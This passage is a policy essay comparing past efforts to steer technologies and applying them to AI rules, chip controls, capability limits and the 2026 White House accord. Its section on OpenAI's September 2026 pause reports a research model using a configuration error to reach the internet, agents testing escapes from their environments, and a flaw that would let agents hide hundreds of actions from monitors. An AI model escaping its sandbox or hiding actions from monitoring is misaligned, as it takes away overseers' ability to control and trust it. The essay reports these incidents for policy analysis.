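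Detailed rules did best when a few companies made the product and could build the change in at the factory. A handful of carmakers sold most American cars, so regulators had few companies to watch, and drivers did not have to do anything differently. The seat-belt interlock is the most useful comparison because the same regulator imposed it on the same companies, but it needed drivers to cooperate.

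Rules were also weaker when a great many parties had to comply, such as the farmers and millers who handled StarLink maize or the millions of organisations that the GDPR covers.

Visible harm mattered mainly because it won votes in Congress, which passed the drug laws and the car safety law after disasters or scandals. The recombinant DNA rules came before the research had hurt anybody, and researchers followed them because NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw the money. A detailed rule can therefore work early, but only if somebody has that kind of power over the people it covers.

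The broad halts that lasted were on things that few people badly wanted or that they could get another way. European farmers could import GM feed, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease could have their embryos tested. Whether a halt lasts depends on how much the people able to break it would gain. The law on LSD kept out drug companies, which had little to gain, but not students who wanted the drug for its own sake. The American restriction did not stop the couple whom John Zhang treated in Mexico, who had no good alternative. Golden Rice might have helped children in the Philippines, but they had no way to overrule a court.

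A short halt, like the one in 1974, can also hold when the technology promises a large benefit. None of the four halts in the table concerned a product in widespread use. Among the cases, the only outright ban on such a product is the one on leaded petrol for road vehicles, and American drivers had been buying unleaded for two decades by the time it took effect in 1996. Europe's 2035 limit on new petrol cars is a harder test, and the EU is already softening it.

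Attempts to replace one technology with another succeeded only when the alternative was good enough to use. California's sales quota and Norway's tax breaks for electric cars did little until batteries were cheap, whereas the Dutch could replace car trips with bicycles they already had. The US government's requirement that its agencies buy products using the OSI network protocols failed because the protocols OSI was meant to replace, TCP/IP, already worked.

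Redirection could come early. ARPA and NSF chose TCP/IP before there was an internet industry, and doing so cost them far less than Norway now gives up in tax each year. But a government that chooses early can choose wrongly, as France did when it backed Minitel over Cyclades.

Detailed rules had the most trouble with things that people could copy. Vermeer compares four technologies and finds that officials had physical things to control in nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the internet, but not in encryption. Yet the GDPR and China's filter both govern information, which is as easy to copy as software, and both have lasted. The difference is how many evaders each policy could tolerate. The NSA wanted to read the messages of foreign governments and criminals, who were the people most willing to look for better software. Limits on encryption would therefore fail if only 1% of users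 escaped them, as long as those were the users the NSA wanted to monitor. China's filter can tolerate 1% of users reading banned news because it still keeps that news from the other 99%. A ban on mirror bacteria is the extreme case, since it could be defeated if anyone anywhere succeeded in making them.

### Competition and the case of Japan

Allan Dafoe has a theory that would explain why the halts that lasted were on technologies that offered little advantage. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and described the theory in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. He noticed that scholars who study how one invention came about usually find people arguing and making choices that could have gone differently, while scholars who compare societies over centuries usually find technology moving in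 much the same direction everywhere.

Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics are each right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom explain ripples by wind and thrown stones while another explains the tide by the Moon. He argues that military and economic competition drives the history of technology as the Moon drives the tide. A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, those that refused must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources. The critics had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People can still choose freely among options that don't put them at a competitive disadvantage.

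The theory allows for long delays. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one refuses a technology that adds one percentage point a year to the other's growth. After 20 years the other country is 22% richer, a gap that a determined government could tolerate. After 200 years it is more than seven times as rich.

Japan is Dafoe's main example. Japanese armies had used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in the early 1600s, wanted the samurai, the warrior class, at the top of society. According to Dafoe, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. Japan also kept most foreigners out, and this order lasted more than two centuries.

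In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind, and he demonstrated their cannon. He said he would return in a year with more ships, and he did. After fifteen years of upheaval, the Tokugawa government fell in 1868, and new leaders ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor sent people abroad to learn Western industry. In 1905 Japan won a war against Russia.

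Historians doubt that Japan gave up guns this completely. David Howell argued in 2009 that farmers kept large numbers of them to protect crops from animals. That weakens the claim that the country forgot the technology, but not the point about 1853, since old matchlocks were no use against Perry's cannon. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island. On the steppes of Asia, a neighbour would have invaded much sooner.

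Some of the cases also fit the theory. Competition from France helped end Britain's red-flag rules for light vehicles. China adopted the internet, as nearly every country did, but chose how to filter it. Europe's halt on GM crops survived partly because imports kept its farmers competitive.

Wiblin objected that a country like Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, does not set its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but said that warnings about falling behind a rival still strongly influence politics. He also cited Britain's small local electricity systems, which suited the country's taste for local control and survived until they became too expensive and war increased the pressure for a national grid. He dated that change to the Second World War, though Parliament had ordered a national grid in 1926.

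The theory's weak point is the word "eventually", because a law that fails after two centuries has still worked throughout the lifetimes of everyone alive when it passed. The Tokugawa shoguns got more than two hundred years of the society they wanted, which most governments would call a success.

Dafoe is also doubtful about steering by speeding up a safer technology. The seat belt illustrates the hope, since in principle somebody could have invented it before the car. But choosing well between two paths means finding two that would both work, which is knowledge companies pay a lot for, and then foreseeing where each will lead. The internet's planners found a path that worked but did not foresee where it would lead.

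### The Mechanize essay and Drago's reply

Barnett and colleagues take determinism much further in their October 2025 essay. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. Three weeks later, Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism*, which names their view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Both sides have a commercial interest in their own conclusion: Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users.

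Barnett and colleagues cite cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science. Drago accepts this but says it shows only that one invention makes the next possible, and that people still choose what to work on first. Defences against hacking, for instance, need not come after the attacks.

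Simultaneous invention is good evidence that it is hard to prevent an invention for long, but few of the actions in the table tried to. Most tried to change what people did with something that already existed or that several teams already knew how to make.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that societies can develop similar technologies and institutions separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, monumental buildings and professional armies. Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, which some historians explain by their lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that they could have pushed handcarts, and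 that the Incas of South America had llamas but used them only to carry loads on their backs.

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, criticises the reply a determinist might give, that such societies were too unlike modern ones to count. If only societies with stone monuments and standing armies count as civilisations, then civilisations converge on those features by definition.

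Drago's examples refute a law without exceptions, but they are weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in roughly the same order. Mexico eventually got carts through the Spanish conquest, which is the process Dafoe describes.

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had substitutes in coal, oil and gas, and this premise matters most for steering. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They add that smugglers defeated Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery.

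The point about substitutes agrees with the table, but the nuclear example is less clear than they suggest. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries have been able to make or acquire them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Nobody prevented the weapon's development, but most countries that could have had it went without. Many of them had a kind of substitute in an ally that promised to protect them.

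Drago's best argument is that people can create a substitute where none exists. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while they could not compete with coal, and mass production then made them cheap. He overstates the result, since renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half, but electric cars followed the same course. People may be able to give up a technology in twenty years that they depend on today, if somebody pays for the alternative.

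He also complains that nothing could prove the theory wrong, because if people give up a technology, a determinist can say its advantage was never decisive. To test the theory fairly, somebody would have to rate the advantages of many technologies without knowing what became of them, and then check which ones people gave up. Neither side does this. The table can't settle the matter either, because none of the lasting halts in it concerned a technology that promised quick and overwhelming gains.

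From these premises Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI able to do whole jobs is inevitable. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Drago thinks AI that assists people could stay competitive, partly because it would have more customers and so improve faster. He supported this with the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, but that evidence is out of date, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barnett and colleagues also hold that full automation would be good. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response by a writer who is mostly sympathetic to determinism, objects that they support this claim only with possibilities.

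Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, takes a position between the two in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, which considers how different technology would be if human history ran again. Inventions often combine existing parts, so there are far more possibilities than anyone can explore. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An idea that gets an early lead, often by luck, attracts more work and pulls further ahead. But the useful combinations may be few, and inventors can reach the same facts of nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that policy can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a lot, but that the major kinds will tend to turn up eventually.

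The cases suggest that policy determined who had electric cars and GM crops and when, though nobody prevented either from existing. The differences between countries have lasted for decades.

### Technologies that people abandoned

Maas has gathered evidence that people refuse technologies more often than determinists think. His survey of delayed and abandoned technologies contains about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need further study. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his short account of the survey, reports that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Most of the 31 to 38 countries that considered or started a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

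Maas accepts that some of these technologies did not work, so giving them up took no restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were dangerous and expensive. But he argues that people looking back are too quick to assume this, because once a government drops a project, they suppose it would have gone ahead if it had been any good. In a few cases, he finds that officials really were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

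The objection is stronger than he allows. He attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers' tastes, but its battery was also very poor. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States did launch needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. In both cases, as in the lasting halts, people gave up something for which they had a better substitute. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes support his case much better.

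Maas counts the Tokugawa policy on firearms as a case of restraint, while Dafoe uses it to show that restraint ends. They agree on what happened but differ over whether 250 years is a long time, and the answer depends on what the restraint was for.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarises work by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, describes three technologies that were held back for reasons other than whether they would work. Geoengineering would cool the planet by such means as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. The summary estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but campaigners and climate scientists have prevented most of the research. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it far more expensive. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect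 volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines a month or more sooner, but the first one for covid came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts credits strong social norms, especially when enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and would also lose its standing among doctors. Officials have little reason to relax such rules, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something beneficial. This incentive partly caused the drug lag. Memorable disasters such as the Fukushima reactor accident help a technology's opponents for decades.

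Restrictions can also make a technology look worse than it could be. Solar panels got cheaper as their builders gained practice, but reactor builders had fewer chances to learn, so nuclear power stayed expensive. Controls on psychedelics had a similar effect.

AI Impacts says the main weakness of its cases is that it is hard to tell who was really tempted to break the halts. Society would gain from cooler summers or earlier vaccines, but no company could collect most of that gain. So the halts in these three cases held for the same reason as those on GM crops and embryo editing, because nobody in a position to break them stood to gain very much.

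### Ways round the dilemma of control

Competition helps explain which halts last, but it does little to explain how carmakers came to clean up their exhausts decades after the car had become entrenched. Parson offers a more useful explanation in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He argues that people need both knowledge of the harm and the power to act on it to control a risk, but that society can escape Collingridge's dilemma if one is strong enough to make up for weakness in the other.

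When a product does harm in a way that is already familiar, people understand the problem well from the start. Supporters of control often lose their first attempt or two, but their case gets stronger over time. With exhaust limits, the growing number of cars made it harder to claim that their fumes were too small to matter, and improvements in equipment made it harder to claim that a cleaner car was impossible.

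Knowledge is poorer for nuclear reactors and airliners, because serious accidents are too rare to learn much from. But a fairly small number of skilled organisations run them, and hardly anybody opposes strict safety in principle, so engineers can add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which one will be needed.

Scientific research is the extreme case. When biologists first joined DNA from different species, or physicists planned collisions that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth, nobody could estimate the danger well. But control was easy because governments paid for the work and the scientists knew each other. Control gets harder when private companies pay, as they now do for some research on embryo editing.

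Requiring proof before sale is another solution, though Parson does not discuss it. It works for drugs because a single trial can reveal most of a drug's main effects in a few years, but no trial of that length could have revealed what cars would do to cities.

Parson also describes risks that societies have handled more slowly and with more conflict. Some harms arise in ways that nobody knew about. One example is smog from car exhaust, which Arie Haagen-Smit explained in Los Angeles around 1950, some twenty years before Congress set strict limits on emissions. Parson expects a new kind of harm to cause more delay than a new kind of technology. Other risks, such as those of smartphones for teenagers, depend mostly on how people respond, so a regulator would have to control behaviour instead of a product.

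The remaining difficulty is with technologies that group different things under one name, such as GM organisms or artificial intelligence. A rule that applies to everything with that name is likely to cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. Critics made much the same complaint about Europe's treatment of gene-edited plants.

Parson expects more of these hard cases, so he would have governments act sooner and on weaker evidence, sometimes by restricting the research itself. He would let assessors speculate in a disciplined way about how people might want to use an invention, and give expert agencies more power to decide what the rules cover. He admits this would move authority from elected politicians to specialists. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines worked much like this. Cambridge's board of residents suggests the public can still have some say in such a system.

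### Weak points in the comparison

The table covers only famous cases. Maas argues that the historical record is biased against restraint because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were. He compares the unbuilt weapons to a giant wooden tower that once stood near modern Peshawar. Lightning burned it down repeatedly, and historians know the stone buildings of the period much better. His own list of technologies that people gave up cannot show how common restraint is, because it doesn't count the technologies they pursued.

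These cases also make it hard to separate the effect of grain from the effect of stage. All four halts in the table came before use or at first use, while the detailed rules that most clearly saved lives came when cars were already in wide use. The cases don't show how a ban on cars in 1966 would have gone, or whether crash standards in 1908 would have held. There are also few cases. If stage made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the seventeen actions, four or more would land among the seven late actions about one time in seven.

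Most judgments about whether steering changed a technology rest on guesses about what would have happened without it. A few cases allow a real comparison, such as Norway with Sweden, American drug law with British, and rare diseases with those too common to qualify for the orphan drug subsidy. Embryo editing, GM crops outside Spain and Portugal, and the recombinant DNA rules have no such comparison. Most of these were early actions, so the evidence is weakest for the stage when steering would be easiest.

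## What the record implies for governing AI

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, but *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, does not exist yet. The table sorts the main attempts to steer both by how broad or detailed each one is, with its closest historical case.

| Measure | Grain | Status in early December 2026 | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
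| American controls on AI chip exports | Coarse | In force, widened in November | Encryption export limits |
| Calls to ban or halt superintelligence | Coarse | Petitions only | Mirror bacteria |
| OpenAI's agreed limits on capability | Coarse | Proposed 30 November, Anthropic replied 4 December | The 1974 halt on DNA experiments |
| EU AI Act's duties | Fine | Partly in force, some postponed to 2027 and 2028 | GDPR |
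| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Fine for image software, coarse for the apps | In force since 2 December | Bans on gene-edited babies |
| Company safety frameworks | Fine | In use, written and judged by the companies | Laboratory rules for recombinant DNA |
| Audits under the White House accord | Fine | Auditors due by 31 December, voluntary | Carmakers certifying their own cars |

### Chip controls and calls for a ban

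The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The restriction is coarse steering because it affects which countries can build the strongest AI. But Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

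Like the encryption limits of the 1990s, American controls on chip exports give up American companies' sales to keep a technology from rivals, and they give foreign suppliers a reason to fill the gap. But one copied program was enough to defeat the encryption limits, whereas a company needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, and very few factories can make the best ones. The chip controls can therefore work despite some smuggling. Vermeer thought AI might suit international controls like those on nuclear technology if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. He advised caution about copying the encryption controls.

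In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and leading AI researchers, signed a letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major company did, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

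Like the warning about mirror bacteria, this concerns something that does not exist yet and sets no date for review. But hardly anyone would profit from a whole mirror bacterium, while several of the world's richest companies are competing to build more capable AI. Biologists could also recognise a mirror bacterium, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

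In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on numerical limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI that perfectly shared its makers' aims could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

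Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already proposed *perplexity* as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each correct next word. If a model gives one correct word a probability of one half and the next an eighth, the geometric mean is a quarter and the perplexity is 4. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a score that companies agree not to go below.

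In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published his company's own figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. He pointed out that perplexity measures a model after it has learned from large amounts of text but before *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

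In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a limit would miss. Models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models on an index of general capability, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the best models gain 10 points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5, so a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. A real limit would also give those companies more reason to improve their models by other means.

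A researcher at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, still prefers perplexity to counting computing power, because companies keep getting more out of the same number of chips (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures.

Exhaust limits worked because they capped the weight of the pollutant itself. The Orphan Drug Act instead used the number of patients as a stand-in for whether a drug would lose money, and companies divided common diseases into rare ones to qualify. Perplexity is also a stand-in, so companies could meet a limit on it while building the systems the limit was supposed to prevent.

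The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments is the closest case to OpenAI's proposal because the biologists doing the work proposed the limit themselves. But they named two types of experiment to halt and the meeting that would review the halt. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a company that must show it can monitor its models before building stronger ones has a reason to invest in monitoring. The 1970 exhaust law gave carmakers a similar reason to develop the catalytic converter, but it also set deadlines that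 the government could enforce.

### European rules and company promises

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed duties according to risk. Since August 2025, makers of the largest general-purpose models have had to test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

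The AI Act follows the GDPR in covering foreign companies that serve people in the EU and in setting fines as a share of worldwide revenue. Most companies would rather comply than give up European customers. But the GDPR deals with a familiar harm, and people can complain when a company misuses their data. Some of the act's duties concern accidents that have not happened yet, so regulators will find it harder to tell whether a company has done enough.

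The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Like the bans on gene-edited babies, it forbids one use without restricting the underlying technology. But embryo editing needs a clinic and few people want it, whereas anybody with a decent computer can run image software at home. The ban can still do good if some people evade it, because each app that closes means fewer victims.

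Companies also write rules for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the American biosafety levels, which resemble the four laboratory levels that NIH set out in 1976. Under these levels, the company must add safeguards as its models become capable of more dangerous things. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments that airlines and nuclear operators must make.

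The comparison with NIH's rules fails on two points. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, whereas an AI company judges its own compliance. Biologists could also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but AI has no equivalent because a weakened model would lack the abilities the company wants.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission oversees federal AI policy (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines.

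Each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The standards for internal controls are due in January, after the companies have chosen their auditors (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

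American carmakers also certify their own products, but they do so against a published standard, and NHTSA can test the cars and order a recall. The accord has no equivalent yet. Under the accord, companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, whereas the FDA's reviewers work for the government, even though drug companies' fees pay for much of the review programme.

### The pause of September 2026

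In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October.

| | Biologists' halt, 1974 | OpenAI's pause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee of scientists asked everyone in the field | OpenAI, for itself |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment worldwide | Training and testing of its most capable models |
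| How long | Seven months | Less than a month |
| What ended it | An international meeting agreed on safety rules | OpenAI fixed flaws that its own tests had found |
| Who could check | Colleagues who knew each other and shared materials | OpenAI, and anyone it let in |

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, during the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. OpenAI also cut off internet access for this training.

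Outside groups did some checking of OpenAI's systems, separately from the pause. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but as of October they had not verified this.

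The pause was therefore more like an airline grounding its planes to repair a fault than like the scientists' halt in 1974. It shows that a company can stop when it finds a specific problem, even when, as OpenAI says, stopping puts it at a real competitive disadvantage. It doesn't show that rivals would stop together, as the scientists did, so that nobody lost ground by waiting. By 11 September Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

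### Five features that decide which cases fit

Detailed rules worked best when a few companies made the product. The strongest AI models fit this pattern because they need huge amounts of computing power, data and energy. But older levels of capability soon become cheap. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that this much training would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. Within a few years, companies could have trained models well above the computing threshold without being covered, because they would have spent less than $100 million.

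When a company runs an AI model on its own computers, customers never hold the model, and the company can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. A regulator can therefore act through the company. But a trained model is a file, and if a company publishes it or a thief takes it, nobody can recall the copies. Officials had the same problem with encryption software in the 1990s. A rule about such a model has to take effect before the model leaves the company.

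Competition between states is the main reason to doubt that a broad halt would last. Dafoe argues that people can refuse a technology only while refusing doesn't leave them much weaker than their rivals. Cloning would have taken decades to give a country any advantage, but AI can already write software and find security flaws. Altman and Brockman describe countries as having a growing stake in the most capable systems. The hopeful precedent is that many countries have gone without nuclear weapons, though many of them relied on a powerful ally. Of the measures now in force, only the EU's rules bind both American and Chinese companies.

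Today's AI is already a partial substitute for superintelligence. If governments capped AI at some higher level of ability, people would keep the tools below the cap, many of which could still help with medicine or programming. They would therefore give up much less under a limit on future systems than under a ban on current ones. But today's AI can't take the place of superintelligence for a government that fears a rival will build something stronger.

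A single country could also ban the building of powerful AI and buy AI services from abroad, much as Europe imports GM soybeans. Its citizens would lose little, but the ban would not protect them from an accident elsewhere.

AI differs from cars and drugs most in speed. Eighty years passed between Benz's patent and the American car safety act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some of its duties will now begin more than six years later. Drug trials often take years, and a company usually replaces an AI model several times in that period. But companies can also correct AI faster. Most American cars on the road in 2012 still lacked electronic stability control, whereas a company can update a model on its own servers for every customer in a day.

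### What earlier readers of history concluded

Vermeer thinks different kinds of AI call for different precedents. Besides the nuclear comparison, he suggests light governance like the internet's for AI that poses little risk, and something like the rules on genetic engineering for AI that is easy to get but could be very dangerous. This is sensible, but a single model may belong in all three groups. The same system can draft a letter, help a student with biology and help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software, so officials would have to sort uses as well as models.

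The 2025 California report recommended making companies disclose how they manage risks, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and requiring reports of serious incidents. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which hid what its own researchers knew about smoking. California enacted a law along these lines in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The history of American steamboats supports going further, with a central regulator that employs experts. An act of 1838 required inspectors to certify that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and local judges chose the inspectors. Boats kept exploding. In 1852, 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people, Congress specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed patchy, and in 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, sailing with a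 badly repaired boiler, blew up and by some estimates killed more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, which could also limit how many passengers a boat carried.

This history counts against S.B. 1047, which measured how a company trained a model instead of what the model could do. It also counts against the White House accord unless the January standards are more specific than the 1838 act. But Congress took 33 years and several disasters to regulate steamboats effectively, so the example is less reassuring for a technology whose first disaster might be irreversible.

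*AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington policy institute, argues against steering AI's direction at all. The inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it years later, and if inventors cannot predict how their inventions will be used, officials are unlikely to do better. Blocking a disappointing technology may also prevent later ones that depend on it. Mechanical telephone switches put many women operators out of work, and those who found other jobs often earned less, but the switches led to modern telecommunications, and later generations of women found other work. The essay recommends that governments help displaced workers. It also warns that the largest AI companies, which know more than their regulators, would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

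It argues against a proposal to steer companies away from AI that replaces workers without raising productivity much, so it has little bearing on dangerous accidents. It is persuasive on that proposal, because officials would have to forecast how a tool will affect hiring across the whole economy. The successful cases of steering required easier judgements. A regulator could measure the force on a crash-test dummy's chest or the grams of carbon monoxide in exhaust without knowing how cars would affect employment.

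The sharpest disagreement is between EIG, which assumes that nobody can foresee AI's effects, and the California report, which assumes that companies will often know about a danger before the public does. Both can be right, because a company that cannot predict how AI will affect jobs may still know that its model escaped from a test. That favours compulsory reporting of incidents, which requires no forecast. The cases of steamboats and the accord also raise the question of whether anyone outside the company can act on what it reports.

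### Detailed rules now, or broad limits while they are still possible

The record supports detailed rules more strongly than broad halts. Car safety rules, which applied to a few manufacturers, came late but still saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and regulators could tighten or loosen them as they learned. Broad halts lasted only where people had little to gain by breaking them, which is not true of AI. A limit based on a poor measure could slow useful research while dangerous work continued under another name. Detailed rules also need less agreement between countries, since the EU can impose duties on everyone who sells there without waiting for China or the United States.

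Those who want a broad limit can reply that detailed rules improved through accidents. Congress tightened the law on drugs and cars only after many deaths, which people could count and respond to. If companies lost control of a system much more capable than people, there might be no chance to correct the mistake, so rules that improve after each failure would be unsuitable. No government in these cases took away a popular product that had no good substitute. If superintelligence needs a limit, the limit will be easiest to set before companies sell the technology and governments depend on it.

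The choice therefore depends largely on whether a harm would leave time to learn from it. Fake images, biased hiring software and most security flaws would, so detailed rules are the better choice for them. A broad limit makes sense only for systems that might escape control, and the record has no example of such a limit succeeding against strong competition between states. The 1970s halt worked because only a few people did the research and they could see whether others complied. A few companies still build the strongest AI, and their chips can be counted, but outsiders cannot see what the companies train on them.

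Some detailed rules would make a broad limit more practical. Compulsory incident reports, a register of large chip clusters, and auditors with access to training records would help prevent ordinary accidents and let rivals check whether others were keeping to a limit. The White House accord could be a start if the auditors report to someone other than the companies that hire them. Asking for these measures now does not require settling how capable AI should be allowed to become, but without them an agreed limit would depend on each company's word.
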